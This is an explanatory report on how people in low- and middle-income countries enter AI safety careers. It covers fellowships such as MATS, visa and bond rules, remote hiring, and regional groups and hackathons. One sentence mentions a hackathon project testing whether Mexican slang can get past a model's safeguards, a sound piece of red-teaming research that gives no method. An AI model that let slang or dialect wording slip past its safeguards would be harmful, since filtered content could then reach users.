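# Routes into AI safety careers for people in low- and middle-income countries

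## What makes an AI safety career harder to start from a low- or middle-income country?

AI safety is technical, policy and organisational work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Some people in the field run experiments on AI models to find out how they fail, some work on regulation, and some run the courses and organisations that the researchers depend on. The profession is small and young. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on these risks in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. Part of that growth came from field-building, which brings people into a field and supports them there.

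Much of AI safety's early money and many of its early recruits came from effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find out what helps others most and then do it. People use its public discussion site, the EA Forum, to announce programmes, compare rejection letters, argue about hiring and discuss the field's geography. In 2026, for instance, *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people* argued that African researchers and civil servants have had almost no exposure to AI safety, and *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, by a Brazilian researcher, mapped the work under way in that region. Forum posts are candid and first-hand, but most rest on one person's experience, and people who gave up on the field early seldom write them.

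Low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) are those below the World Bank's high-income threshold. Every July, the Bank sorts economies into four classes by gross national income per person. *Who moves up and why* (World Bank, 2026) sets out the classes of 218 economies until June 2027, and about 11% of them are low-income. In the year to June 2026, the upper limits were $1,135 per person for low-income economies, $4,495 for lower-middle-income economies and $13,935 for upper-middle-income economies. The limits change slightly each year with inflation. For the current year, the two lower limits are $1,175 and $4,635, according to GetMarks' *World Bank Releases FY2026–27*, a summary for exam candidates.

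The term "low- and middle-income countries" covers countries whose average incomes differ by a factor of twelve or more. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Mapped* lists China, Brazil, Mexico and Türkiye as upper-middle-income and India as lower-middle-income. A country's income class is also a poor guide to any one person's prospects, because a country can change class without making it easier for its residents to apply for a fellowship in California. Jordan moved up this year mainly because its statisticians found the economy was nearly 10% larger than they had thought, and Togo because a census cut its population estimate by 11.7%.

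### The usual path, and the step where location starts to matter

People typically enter the field through an introductory course, then a first project, then a mentored fellowship (a fixed-term, usually funded, period of research or training), and then a job. The 2026 EA Forum post *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* arranges several dozen programmes in a similar order, from things anyone can start this week to the most competitive fellowships. The grid was filled in with the help of an AI model, and the post describes the placements as partly guesswork, so it is only a rough guide.

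Location matters least for the introductory course, since the best-known provider, BlueDot Impact, teaches online. 80,000 Hours reports that BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now have full-time AI safety roles. Many of those people would have entered the field anyway. 80,000 Hours supposes, for the sake of argument, that the courses made each of them around 10% more likely to join, which would come to nearly 100 careers. It doesn't break these figures down by country.

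People can also do a first project from home. Apart Research runs weekend research hackathons, and SPAR and AI Safety Camp let newcomers work on a research question part-time and online, but participants have to give their time unpaid. One commenter on the grid objected that it placed SPAR and AI Safety Camp beside ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, and suggested a simpler division into part-time unpaid programmes, full-time paid ones and an elite tier. That division is more useful to someone in Kampala or Lima, because the part-time unpaid programmes require free evenings and an internet connection, while most of the others expect participants to attend in person.

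Location becomes a serious obstacle at the mentored fellowship stage. MATS, perhaps the most prestigious of these fellowships, runs its main phase in person in Berkeley and London, and allows remote participation only case by case, for exceptional candidates. OpenAI, by contrast, offered its 2026 *Safety Fellowship* either remotely or in Berkeley. The rejection-letter post sorts failed applicants into groups such as near misses and people who need more training, but its categories exclude people who could not get a visa, lived in the wrong place or could not fund the trip, which the post notes had nothing to do with their talent. Organisers in Nepal, who describe their own course in Manifund's *AI Safety Nepal*, hope its graduates will go on to SPAR, MATS and similar programmes, so even people who start with a local course can later face these barriers.

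AI safety careers are hard to enter from any country. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers, or one in 18, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of five rounds of applications. Applying also takes unpaid work. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, a log of applications for winter 2026, yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on an unsuccessful application to MATS: four on the general form, thirteen on applications to particular mentors, two on a coding test and three on a work test. MATS also asked for two references.

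Not everyone does a junior programme before a late-stage fellowship. *Where do AI safety fellows go*, a study of 647 alumni profiles from nine late-stage fellowships, found that only 12.4% had done another fellowship beforehand. The true share is probably higher, since the profiles come from LinkedIn and people tend to leave junior programmes off them. Still, many fellows evidently get in without one, presumably because of a degree or previous job, which helps more when the selectors recognise the university or employer. Roughly 80% of the alumni were still working in AI safety, though the author estimated this quickly, using AI tools and personal judgement, and calls the figure directional.

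When hiring, employers often say they prefer candidates in a hub, a city where many AI safety organisations work. When 80,000 Hours advertised posts on its own headhunting team in August 2026, it preferred candidates in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, and for some posts Washington, but it also offered remote options.

### Where the jobs and the fellows are

AI safety jobs and fellows are almost certainly concentrated in the United States and Britain, but only partial figures support this. Nobody appears to have published a count of either by country.

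The fullest source on jobs is *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026), which sorts three years of adverts on the 80,000 Hours job board by skill and type of employer. It discusses geography only for the public sector. Most of the 386 government postings were in the US and the UK, with a few in Singapore, Australia and the European Union, and 215 of them came from a single employer, the UK AI Security Institute. Zurek names no low- or middle-income country among the locations. Because the job board is run from London, it may miss vacancies in Nairobi or São Paulo.

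There is less data on where fellows come from. The study of 647 alumni has no figures on nationality or residence, and the MATS demographic analysis, *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts*, tracks gender and race. Some programmes list their fellows' countries. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* lists fellows from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland, and reports that about one in 100 applicants got in. However, this fellowship is hardly typical because it was held in Africa.

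The *EA Survey 2024* is the nearest substitute for data on where people in AI safety live. It covers effective altruism, the movement that supplied many of the field's recruits. Of its respondents, 34% lived in the United States and 13.5% in the United Kingdom. Germany, the Netherlands, Canada and Australia came next, and the six countries together account for 69%. South East Asia, Africa and the Middle East had few respondents or none. Respondents chose to take part, and many do not work on AI. The survey also records where people live now, so a Kenyan who has moved to London is counted under the United Kingdom. The results give an idea of where the networks are, but they are much weaker evidence of where talent comes from.

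### Obstacles that a visa would not remove

Immigration rules stop some people outright. A career guide for people from LMICs, written by people from India, Malaysia and Colombia, lists difficulties that would remain even if every visa application succeeded. The guide covers EA careers in general and is based on its authors' discussions rather than a survey, so it doesn't show how common each difficulty is. The mechanisms it describes are plausible, and several apply especially strongly to AI safety.

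The first obstacle is English. According to the guide, people need to read, speak and write it fluently to enter influential networks, but many school systems teach neither English to that level nor the conventions of professional correspondence. Fluency matters a great deal in AI safety because selection relies so heavily on writing, including application essays, research proposals, and the posts that newcomers are told to publish to show they can think. The difficulty varies by country. English is the usual language of instruction at Indian engineering colleges but a foreign language at most Colombian ones.

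University admissions can also keep students out of relevant fields. Career advice written for Americans tends to assume that students can choose what to study and change course later. For example, 80,000 Hours suggests that aspiring researchers take machine learning classes and that people drawn to policy study economics and volunteer on a campaign. In India, according to the guide, entrance exams or final school marks decide most admissions. Popular subjects have higher cut-offs, which bring more prestige, and students end up in the field their marks allow. A nineteen-year-old who becomes interested in AI safety while studying civil engineering may have no practical way to switch, and would then have to learn the material alongside a full degree.

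The guide mentions family ties, other social obligations and a lack of money to finance a move as obstacles to relocating. It adds that some people simply want to stay where they are, and that the movement should respect this. A lack of savings is also a problem well before a move. The guide recommends building career capital early, meaning the skills, credentials, contacts and resources that open later opportunities, but acknowledges that many people in LMICs cannot afford to spend their time on that alone.

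Living far from the people who do the hiring also makes it harder to get a useful reference. In the MATS analysis, a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation was a stronger signal for selection than any other kind of reference. Someone living near a hub might get one by volunteering for a few months or sharing an office. Someone in a city with no AI safety organisation has to get one remotely, usually from a mentor in an unpaid online programme, which makes those programmes more valuable to that person than their place on the career ladder suggests.

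### Who can afford to wait

A broader version of the money argument appeared on the EA Forum in 2026. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) described six months of trying to enter the field as a freelance web designer. Marais volunteered on projects for two organisations, had advice calls, took a course, attended a conference in London, and did commercial work on the side to pay for it all. By June, Marais had promising leads but no confirmed contract. In a comment, Karen Maria Alston asked whether the system was "selecting for people who can afford extended periods of uncertainty" when it should select those with the most to contribute. Alston's mentor was leaving the field because of family obligations and the need for an income.

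Marais agreed, but wondered whether the selection might be partly appropriate in a field funded by a small pool of donors. An organisation whose next grant is uncertain does have reason to prefer staff who will not panic. But people's ability to stay in such a job depends on savings at least as much as on temperament, so an employer who selects for temperament will also, to a large extent, select for savings.

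Neither Marais nor Alston was writing about LMICs, but the argument applies there too, and the MATS data suggest one way in which being able to wait helps. Across three rounds, information from the application explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, so a good candidate can easily be rejected. Returning applicants did better than first-timers, mostly because more of them passed the early stages, so trying again after a rejection is often sensible. But each attempt takes something like the 22 hours yeedrag spent, plus months of waiting, and a person whose parents depend on their salary will make fewer attempts. Lower living costs help offset this for people who already have a small grant or remote contract, since the money lasts longer in Kathmandu than in Berkeley.

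Recent history shows what happens when such income stops. In 2023, Renan Araujo, who worked on Condor Camp, a talent search among Brazilian university students, wrote an account that divides field-building in LMICs into three phases. It draws on Araujo's work and on conversations with dozens of people running similar projects. Araujo was fairly confident of the description but warned that it simplifies large differences between countries.

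During the growth phase, which lasted until November 2022, funders had money for experiments, including new groups in countries without an AI safety community. Smart generalists with little background in the subject could start a project, and little seemed to be lost if it failed. Organisers often presented AI as one of several threats to future generations, which made it hard to interest people in places that already had many urgent problems.

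The crisis phase began that November with the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major donor. FTX's grants stopped, and for a while other grantmakers became slow and wary. Araujo thought experimental projects suffered most, and many LMIC projects were experimental. Scandals over racism and sexual harassment in the movement did further damage. In Brazil, India and Mexico, professors warned newcomers that the work resembled a doomsday cult.

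Many projects stalled or ended during gaps of a few months between grants. An organiser with savings, or with parents who can help, may be able to wait for the next grant. But Araujo argued that organisers in LMICs more often contribute to household bills, so their families lose income when a grant stops. Many also feel that they will get only a few chances at a good career, and that a year of instability could use one up. So they took other work. When money arrived months later, some had moved on, and others did not want to go through it again. Araujo doesn't say how many people left, but in a country with two or three organisers, losing one can mean losing most of the local contacts and experience.

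In the mainstream phase, which began in March 2023, the success of ChatGPT and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, made AI safety a normal topic of conversation, even in countries without an AI safety community. It became easier to explain a career change into the field to an employer or a parent. Grants returned gradually, but they remained below the level of the growth phase and projects had to meet a higher standard to get them.

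## How do visas and remote work decide which international opportunities are open?

Someone offered a place abroad needs to know whether they may enter the country, do the planned activity there, and accept money for it. Permission for one doesn't guarantee permission for the others. For example, a visitor visa lets a researcher attend a conference in San Francisco but not draw a salary from a nearby lab.

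Fellowships cause the most confusion, because a fellow may see a full-time paid fellowship as a job when the immigration authorities do not. According to an appeal on Manifund, a site where donors fund individual projects, the AI company Anthropic offered an AI safety fellowship to L, a machine learning researcher. Anthropic could not sponsor the visa L needed to work in the UK because the fellowship did not meet the criteria for employment. Anthropic was paying for L's research, but the visa would cost about $4,000: $2,150 for the health surcharge, $1,315 for processing, $440 for the application and $95 for the appointment.

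A fellow in this position needs a visa that doesn't depend on an employer. Britain's Youth Mobility visa is one, but it is open mainly to young people from richer countries such as Australia and Japan, so few people in LMICs can use it. Britain has a similar scheme for Indian citizens, but it awards places by ballot.

### What each visa allows

| Visa | Who has to back the application | What the holder may do | Pay |
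|---|---|---|---|
| US visitor (B-1/B-2) | Nobody | Attend conferences and meetings, make short visits | No US salary; a host may cover expenses |
| US exchange (J-1) | An exchange sponsor approved by the State Department | Research, training or study within the programme | Stipend or salary that the programme allows |
| US extraordinary ability (O-1) | A US employer or agent | Work in the field where they excel | Yes, for the approved work |
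| US specialty job (H-1B) | A US employer | A specific graduate-level job | Salary required |
| UK visitor | Nobody | Attend conferences and meetings, usually for up to six months | No UK salary, with narrow exceptions |
| UK Skilled Worker | An employer with a sponsor licence | A specific eligible job | Salary above a set minimum |
| UK Global Talent | Usually an endorsing body; no employer | Almost any work, including self-employment | Yes |

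The J-1 visa often suits a fellowship in the United States because it covers research scholars, interns and trainees. The organiser doesn't have to employ the fellow, but an approved exchange sponsor has to issue the paperwork. A small charity may need to go through a university or an agency. Some J-1 holders must spend two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B work visa, depending on which country they are from and who funded them.

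The O-1 visa has no lottery or annual limit. Scientists usually qualify by meeting at least three of eight criteria, which include recognised prizes, published research, judging other people's work and high pay. Someone with several well-cited papers has a chance, but a person who has just finished a first research project almost certainly won't qualify.

In Britain, a Skilled Worker visa requires a job offer from a licensed employer. In July 2025 the government raised the usual minimum salary to £41,700, or the going rate for the occupation if that is higher. The Global Talent visa is harder to get because most applicants have to persuade an endorsing body that they are leaders or potential leaders in their field, but holders can change jobs or work for themselves.

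Independent researchers living on grants have no employer to sponsor a Skilled Worker or H-1B visa. Their main options are a Global Talent visa, a J-1 through a host university, or an O-1 through an agent. They can also stay where they are, since a foreign funder can usually pay a researcher in Nairobi, for example, without a visa.

### Bonds and entry bans in the United States

The US government now asks visitors from many poorer countries for a deposit. The State Department's *Countries Subject to Visa Bonds* (2026) lists 50 countries, 30 of them African, whose citizens must post $10,000, $15,000 or $20,000 to receive a visitor visa. The October 2026 list includes Nigeria, Uganda, Ethiopia, Tanzania, Malawi, Nepal and Bangladesh, but not Kenya, India, Brazil, Colombia or South Africa. Even the smallest bond is more than eight years' average income in any low-income country.

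The consular officer sets the bond amount at the interview, and applicants should pay only when the officer tells them to. The government returns the money if the visitor leaves on time through a commercial airport and keeps to the visa's other terms. A third party may post the bond, so a conference or research programme could do it for a guest. Organisers who want African or Nepali participants should probably budget for these refundable bonds.

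Nearly half of the roughly 20,000 applicants covered by the bonds in the first year chose not to pay, and the number of visitor visas issued to citizens of the listed countries fell by 83%, according to Lee (2026), in *US to make visa bond requirements permanent, affecting mostly African countries*. The bonds probably don't account for the whole fall, because some of these countries also face an entry ban.

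Columbia University's *B-1/B-2 Visa Bonds* (2025) explains that the bonds do not apply to J, H or O visas. They therefore affect conferences and short visits much more than jobs or long fellowships, but people often meet a future mentor or employer on those short trips.

An entry ban is more serious than a visa bond requirement, because posting a bond does not overcome it. The US government expanded its ban from 1 January 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *Year-End Immigration Alerts* (2025). Some countries, such as Iran and Haiti, face a near-total bar. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *US State Department plans to impose bonds on tourism and business visas* lists Senegal and Ivory Coast among those under partial restrictions. Nigeria was also in the partial group when the expansion took effect. For most countries in that group, the December 2025 proclamation suspended visitor, student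 and J-1 visas but left H-1B and O-1 visas available. A Nigerian researcher could therefore be eligible for a job at an American lab but barred from a ten-week fellowship in the same city. The lists change often, so applicants should check them again before paying for anything.

### The H-1B lottery and the $100,000 fee

Most companies that want to hire on an H-1B compete for 85,000 places a year, of which 20,000 go to people with advanced American degrees. They register candidates in March for jobs that start in October, so someone who accepts a company's offer in December 2026 could not normally start on a new H-1B before October 2027. Places used to be drawn at random, but in February 2026 the government began to weight the draw towards higher-paid and more skilled applicants, according to IANS's *US report flags sweeping H-1B restrictions* (2026), a summary of an assessment by Congress's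 research service. This change makes people at the start of their careers less likely to be selected.

Universities, non-profits affiliated with them and non-profit research organisations are exempt from the cap, so they can skip the lottery and apply at any time. An AI safety research organisation can qualify, but charitable status alone isn't enough. A charity that mainly runs courses or campaigns would find it harder to show that it is a research organisation.

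In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions for workers who were outside the United States and had no valid H-1B visa, according to Brown Immigration Law's *President Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Fee Proclamation Through 2027* (2025, updated September 2026). The payment mainly affected people hired directly from abroad, because it did not apply to people already in the country who successfully changed status, such as graduating students. Employers exempt from the H-1B cap also had to pay, and their initial petitions for workers who would collect a visa at a consulate fell by 91% in the first eight months, according to IANS.

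Employers do not currently have to pay the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas. A federal court in Washington upheld the fee in December 2025, but Judge Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts struck it down on 8 June 2026 in a case brought by 20 states (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). On 24 July, an appeals court refused to let the government keep charging it during the appeal (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026). The president renewed the fee for another year in September, but this did not lift the court's order, and IANS still described the fee as blocked in mid-October. Brown Immigration Law expects the appeal to run into 2027.

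The government is also trying to introduce a similar charge by another method. In August, the Department of Homeland Security proposed a fee of $103,265 for every petition subject to the annual cap (*Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions*, 2026). Cap-exempt employers would not have to pay it. Stan (2026), in *Trump wants a $103,265 fee on new H-1B visas*, reports that foreign students already in the United States would also be exempt, but the department's own summary contains no such exception and applies the fee to "all H-1B cap-subject petitions". Stan cited a Reuters report that the government could finalise the rule by the end of 2026, but it was still a proposal in October.

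An immigration lawyer quoted in *The Trump administration proposes $103,000 fee for H1-B visas* (Osmonbekov, 2026) thought this version of the fee was more likely to survive in court because the department is using its power to set fees and following the normal rule-making process. The department estimated that the fee would have a significant economic effect on 76% of the small employers it analysed.

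A research non-profit that wants to hire someone in Kampala would not have to pay the new fee, so the old one is the greater threat to it. A start-up would have to pay either fee. The government has also proposed ending the 60-day period that some foreign workers have to find another job after losing one. That would be hard on people whose jobs depend on the next grant.

### MATS, Constellation and OpenAI

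The three programmes differ in how much they depend on a visa. The MATS autumn 2026 fellowship ran for ten weeks from 28 September, with remote places only by exception. It offered $5,000 a month, a computing budget of $8,000 a month, housing, meals and travel, so someone with no savings could afford to take part if they could get in.

The listing for *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow* described the London office as a fallback for people who could not get a US visa. The autumn announcement also mentioned London but did not describe it as a fallback, so applicants should ask whether it is still one. This fallback only helps people who can get a British visa that permits a paid fellowship, and L had trouble with this requirement.

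Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship* brings people who already work full time on AI safety to its Berkeley research centre for three to six months. It does not accept remote fellows and expects them to work on site about three days a week or more. It covers housing, travel and weekday meals but pays no stipend, although it may arrange a paid residency or help someone find funding. It offers guidance on visas but does not promise to sponsor them. For most people in LMICs, it therefore makes more sense to apply after finding a job or grant elsewhere.

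Judging by its listing, OpenAI's *Safety Fellowship* looks the most accessible of the three. The pilot runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 and can be done entirely remotely. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing resources and mentoring. No fellows get access to OpenAI's internal systems, even on site, so working remotely is less of a disadvantage than it might seem. The listing doesn't include visa requirements or the stipend amount.

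### Working from home

People can work remotely without a visa if they stay in a country where they already have the right to work. Introductory courses, part-time projects and hackathons are often open to people anywhere, but paid remote work is harder to find. "Remote" in a job advert often means within one country or within a few hours of the employer's time zone. Nobody seems to have counted how many AI safety jobs are open to people anywhere.

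One way for an employer with no office in the worker's country to hire them is as a contractor, who invoices the organisation and handles their own tax, insurance and pension. This is quick and cheap to arrange, but the worker usually gets no paid leave and little protection if the contract ends. If the organisation directs the work as an ordinary employer would, local authorities may decide that the contractor is an employee and ask for unpaid tax.

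An AI safety organisation can instead hire through an employer of record, a firm that already has a legal entity in the worker's country. The firm signs a local employment contract, runs the payroll and pays the tax, while the organisation manages the work and reimburses the firm. The firm commonly charges several hundred dollars a month for each worker, which is a noticeable cost for a small non-profit but far less than a $100,000 visa fee. A candidate who is told "we can't hire in your country" can ask whether the organisation has looked into using an employer of record.

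Visa restrictions may create some jobs abroad. Britta Glennon, an economist who studies immigration, told Osmonbekov that multinational companies hire more people in their foreign offices when they cannot get H-1B visas for workers. Start-ups have fewer ways to work around a lack of visas. Most AI safety non-profits are closer in size to start-ups than to large multinationals, so any new jobs would probably be at the large AI companies, in cities where they already have offices.

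Remote work has disadvantages. Some employers pay less to people in cheaper countries, although the money may still go further there than a Berkeley salary would in Berkeley. Mentoring is harder when the supervisor's morning is the fellow's evening. The loss of contacts may matter most in the long run. Constellation regards working in person alongside more than 100 researchers and experts as one of the main benefits of its fellowship. African charities also struggle to make contacts among donors. "People fund people they know," said Jackie Odhiambo of Nyanam International, quoted in *The Turning of the Travel Tides* (Ilahuka, 2026). Remote workers can make some of these contacts on one or two trips a year, if their passports allow it.

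### Policy jobs that require citizenship

Some government jobs are closed to foreigners even if they have a visa. Most US federal civil service jobs require American citizenship, and security clearances do too, with rare exceptions. European Union institutions generally recruit permanent officials from citizens of member states. Think tanks and universities are more open, though some of their work also requires a clearance.

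The UK civil service accepts Commonwealth citizens who have the right to work in the UK, except in posts reserved for British nationals. A Kenyan, Indian or Nigerian can therefore be eligible for jobs that are generally closed to a Brazilian or Nepali with the same visa. This could matter at the UK AI Security Institute, the largest government recruiter in Zurek's study. Security vetting is another obstacle because it often requires several years' residence in the UK, a requirement that someone applying from Nairobi would have trouble meeting, whatever their passport.

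### From offer to start date with a Kenyan passport

Suppose a programme in Berkeley offers an engineer in Nairobi a place on 20 July. The programme has the same dates as MATS's autumn fellowship, so applications closed on 7 June and it starts on 28 September. The engineer has ten weeks before the start date.

The engineer should write back the same day to ask which visa the programme expects them to use, who will sponsor it, and what happens if it doesn't arrive. Their chances of entry are fairly good, since Kenya is not on the October 2026 bond list and was not included in the entry ban that took effect in January. The planned work and pay are a greater difficulty. A visitor visa would suit a week of meetings, but probably not ten weeks of research for $5,000 a month, and the engineer shouldn't describe that research to a consular officer as tourism.

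If the programme says it will use a J-1, an approved sponsor first has to issue a certificate, which could take two or three weeks. The engineer then pays the fees, completes the application and books an interview at the embassy in Nairobi. The officer will want evidence that they intend to return to Kenya, such as a job to come back to, family or a place at a university. A recent graduate with none of these is more likely to be refused. Even after a good interview, extra security checks can add weeks, and people who work in advanced computing sometimes face them.

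By the end of August, with four weeks left, the engineer needs to decide whether to switch to London. Kenyans also need a visa for Britain, and a decision usually takes about three weeks after the applicant gives fingerprints, so mid-September would be too late. The programme must confirm that it has a London place and a visa route that allows the stipend. Either government may also need to hold the engineer's passport at some stage, which could complicate the switch.

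If London isn't possible, remote participation is worth requesting, although MATS grants it only case by case. Nairobi is ten hours ahead of Berkeley in September, so a 9 a.m. meeting in California would start at 7 p.m. in Nairobi. A London mentor would be only two hours behind. MATS now runs three fellowships a year, so the engineer could also ask to defer. Another option is to apply to the Cooperative AI Foundation's fellowship in Cape Town. Kenyans can visit South Africa for up to 90 days without a visa, but the engineer would have to check whether that covers a paid fellowship.

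The engineer should keep their job and flat until they have one of these visas or the programme has agreed in writing to remote work.

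## What do local groups and regional fellowships offer, and what have they achieved?

A student in Buenos Aires can take an AI safety course, practise on published experiments, write a short research report and then apply for a paid part-time scholarship without leaving the city. Few other cities in LMICs seem to offer the whole sequence. Local groups elsewhere more often run only an introductory course or a weekend event, so anyone who wants more has to look online or abroad.

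### From a first course to a first paper in Buenos Aires

Eitan Sprejer and Luca De Leo started the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) in 2024. According to its funding appeal, *Help the Argentinian AI safety community grow*, BAISH is probably the largest AI safety group in Latin America, with more than 250 people in its WhatsApp community. When the community had just over 150 members, Sprejer counted only about 30 active ones.

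BAISH's *AI Safety Fundamentals* describes the 13-week course that newcomers usually take first. Each week they spend two or three hours at home on material from BlueDot's online course, then meet on Friday afternoon to discuss it. Nine sessions cover concepts, and in the other four each participant works on a small project with a mentor. To earn a certificate, participants must attend at least seven of the nine concept sessions and finish the project. The group asks for a good level of English, so a local course doesn't remove the language barrier.

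The next step is a weekly programming workshop, where members discuss a recent AI safety paper and then try to reproduce its method in code. This takes about five hours a week, including preparation. It suits beginners because they can compare their results with published ones and don't yet need an original question. Members who want to try original research can then join a research sprint, such as a weekend hackathon, and write a short report.

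AISAR is a scholarship for advanced students. Scholars work in person on a research project for 20 hours a week over six months, and receive $600 a month and a computing budget, according to BAISH's *Our Programs*. The stipend is about $7 an hour, which may be enough for a student who lives with their parents but not for one who supports them. Six people took part in the first round, in the second half of 2025, and the second round has 15 places.

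Sprejer has followed most of this path. After a physics degree at the University of Buenos Aires, Sprejer came second in an Apart hackathon in 2025, won a place on Apart's fellowship and turned the project into a paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Sprejer then received an AISAR scholarship, with a collaborator from Anthropic's fellowship programme. But Sprejer had already worked as an AI scientist and was running the group, so this is not a typical student's experience.

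The group's research record has the same limitation. BAISH lists seven pieces of work by people connected with it: three hackathon reports, two preprints, a workshop paper and a master's thesis. Sprejer or De Leo is an author of all but the thesis, so the list is so far better evidence that the founders can do research from Buenos Aires than that the courses turn beginners into researchers. It's too early to judge the AISAR scholarship by this list, which ends in November 2025, when the first scholars were still at work.

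BAISH says it has helped at least five members get full-time AI safety jobs, at employers including Apart Research and 80,000 Hours. The five include its own directors, who might well have found such jobs anyway. It also helped 20 members get into outside programmes. Many of these were early steps, including eight places at ML4Good (a short bootcamp) and four at SPAR. More than 80 people have taken BAISH's courses.

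### What universities contribute

The group began at the University of Buenos Aires. De Leo recalled in a comment on the EA Forum that a member of staff emailed students for the organisers, vouched for them and came to most sessions. Mailing lists worked well for recruitment, while flyers and a talk at an AI paper club had moderate success. One regular participant was a physics professor who came to learn about reducing bias in research and found that the subject was much broader.

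A university's endorsement is valuable because a new group has no reputation of its own, and students may never have heard of AI safety. University mailing lists give organisers a cheap way to reach people with the right technical background. For example, the AISAR scholarship team used a university list to advertise an online talk by Nora Ammann of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (Martinez Suñé, 2025, *Seminario AISAR*).

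Universities can also support local groups and fellowships. In Mexico, university and government partners provided free venues for a hackathon, and most participants came from two partner universities. The University of Cape Town's AI Initiative offered research positions and institutional support to the fellowship there.

Latin American universities do not yet seem to have a permanent laboratory for technical AI safety, with academic posts and computing power. Students who write a good report over a weekend may then find no local supervisor to help them continue. Programmes such as AISAR partly fill the gap, but for six months at a time.

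### The Global South AI Safety Hackathon

In June 2026, Apart Research and regional partners ran a 48-hour hackathon for people in Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Teams worked at one of 17 sites or remotely, and wrote reports of four to eight pages on technical safety, AI security, responsible AI or governance. They submitted 216 projects, about 130 of them from the cities with sites.

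The organiser in Bogotá was a political scientist who had never attended a hackathon and had six weeks to prepare one while working full-time. AI agents built the website and drafted messages to professors and local technology groups. Those messages attracted nearly all the applicants, while $180 of LinkedIn advertising produced one application. The application form included questions about which problem people wanted to work on and how they would start.

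In all, 179 people applied for about 40 places. The organiser accepted around 60 to allow for dropouts, and 33 came. Working in 11 teams, 25 of them submitted reports. A national election on the final day kept some people away. The venue's internet was unreliable, and participants used their own mobile data and paid their own computing bills.

Mexico had sites in Mérida and Guadalajara. AI Safety México reports that 106 people registered and 65 attended, three of them online. They submitted 19 projects, on subjects such as whether Mexican slang can get past a model's safeguards. Many arrived expecting to build a product, but this became clear in a three-hour practice session on the first day, early enough for mentors to steer them towards research. None had published or done research in AI safety before.

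### Testing the hackathon's results

Apart divided its six prizes by region, with three for Latin America, two for Asia-Pacific and one for Africa. Colombian teams won all three Latin American prizes, and two of those teams were from the Bogotá site. They therefore finished ahead of other Latin American teams, but not necessarily ahead of teams from other regions.

The overall scores are more informative. Six of the Bogotá site's 11 projects ranked in the top fifth of all entries, where about two would be expected, according to rankings its organiser compiled from Apart's internal catalogue. That is a strong result for a first attempt. But the site had selected its participants from a large pool and favoured those who had already engaged with AI safety, so it is hard to know how much the site contributed.

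Mexico did less well. Of its 19 projects, one reached the top fifth and four reached the top half, whereas an average set would have had about four in the top fifth and nine or ten in the top half. AI Safety México considers the result notable for a group with so little experience. Below-average scores are understandable at an event for beginners, but they do not fit well with the organisers' conclusion that prior experience mattered less than they had expected.

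Only two of the six winning teams gave a city with a site as their location. The third Colombian team, for instance, worked remotely from Cali. Strong teams can evidently manage without a site, but sites may still matter for people who don't yet have a team.

In Apart's survey after the event, 14 of 16 respondents from the Bogotá site said they were trying to move into AI safety. The other 17 attendees did not answer. People who enjoyed the weekend were probably more likely to respond, so 88% probably overstates the share of all attendees trying to enter the field. If none of the 17 is trying to, the share is 42%. Some of the 14 were presumably interested before the event, given how the organiser chose attendees.

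Wanting a job in AI safety is very different from getting one. By November 2025, more than 5,000 people had taken part in Apart Research's hackathons worldwide, 105 had become Apart fellows and 30 had found placements at AI safety organisations, or roughly one placement for every 170 participants. Apart expects it has missed some career changes, and many participants were never looking for a new career. Still, the ratio is a better guide to a newcomer's chances than the Bogotá survey.

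Hackathons help a few people reach the next stage. One Mexican project, on how a middle power could protect its sovereignty over AI, won a place on Apart's remote fellowship, where participants spend four to six months turning a proposal into a paper. Most other hackathon participants will need another programme or a local mentor to continue.

### Paid fellowships in Africa

The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship in Cape Town resembles MATS more than a hackathon. AI Safety South Africa ran it from January to April 2026 for ten fellows, who studied questions such as how groups of AI agents can work together safely. They had research managers as well as mentors from Google DeepMind, MIT and other institutions. One fellow, Omer Abead, built a test of whether AI agents can judge when to share private information.

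The Cape Town programme had far too few places to meet demand. Over 1,000 people had applied before the deadline, and about one in 100 applicants was accepted. This rate doesn't prove that Cape Town was harder to enter than MATS, because acceptance rates depend on how many unsuitable people apply.

The fellowship was open to people from outside Africa, including those from rich countries. Going by the Cooperative AI Foundation's list of eight countries, at least three of the ten fellows came from rich countries and at most four from African ones. AI Safety South Africa chose this mix deliberately. It wanted to open a path for African researchers, but also to attract foreigners who face strict visa rules elsewhere and to make Cape Town an international centre for AI safety. A mixed group gives local researchers contacts but leaves fewer places for Africans.

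Before the programme, the organisers estimated that each place would cost about $20,500. Stipends made up 46% of this, or roughly $9,400 per fellow over three months. Accommodation made up 10%, research managers' salaries 9% and travel 5%. The rest covered costs such as meals, a retreat and administration. At that point the organisers had money for six fellows and hoped to fund 12 to 15.

It is too soon to know how the fellowship has affected the fellows' careers. The fellows presented posters, and more than 80 guests attended a closing showcase. These suggest that the programme was well run, but not that it led to jobs. Leo Hyams, who directs AI Safety South Africa, called the outcomes "phenomenal", a strong claim to make so soon after the programme ended.

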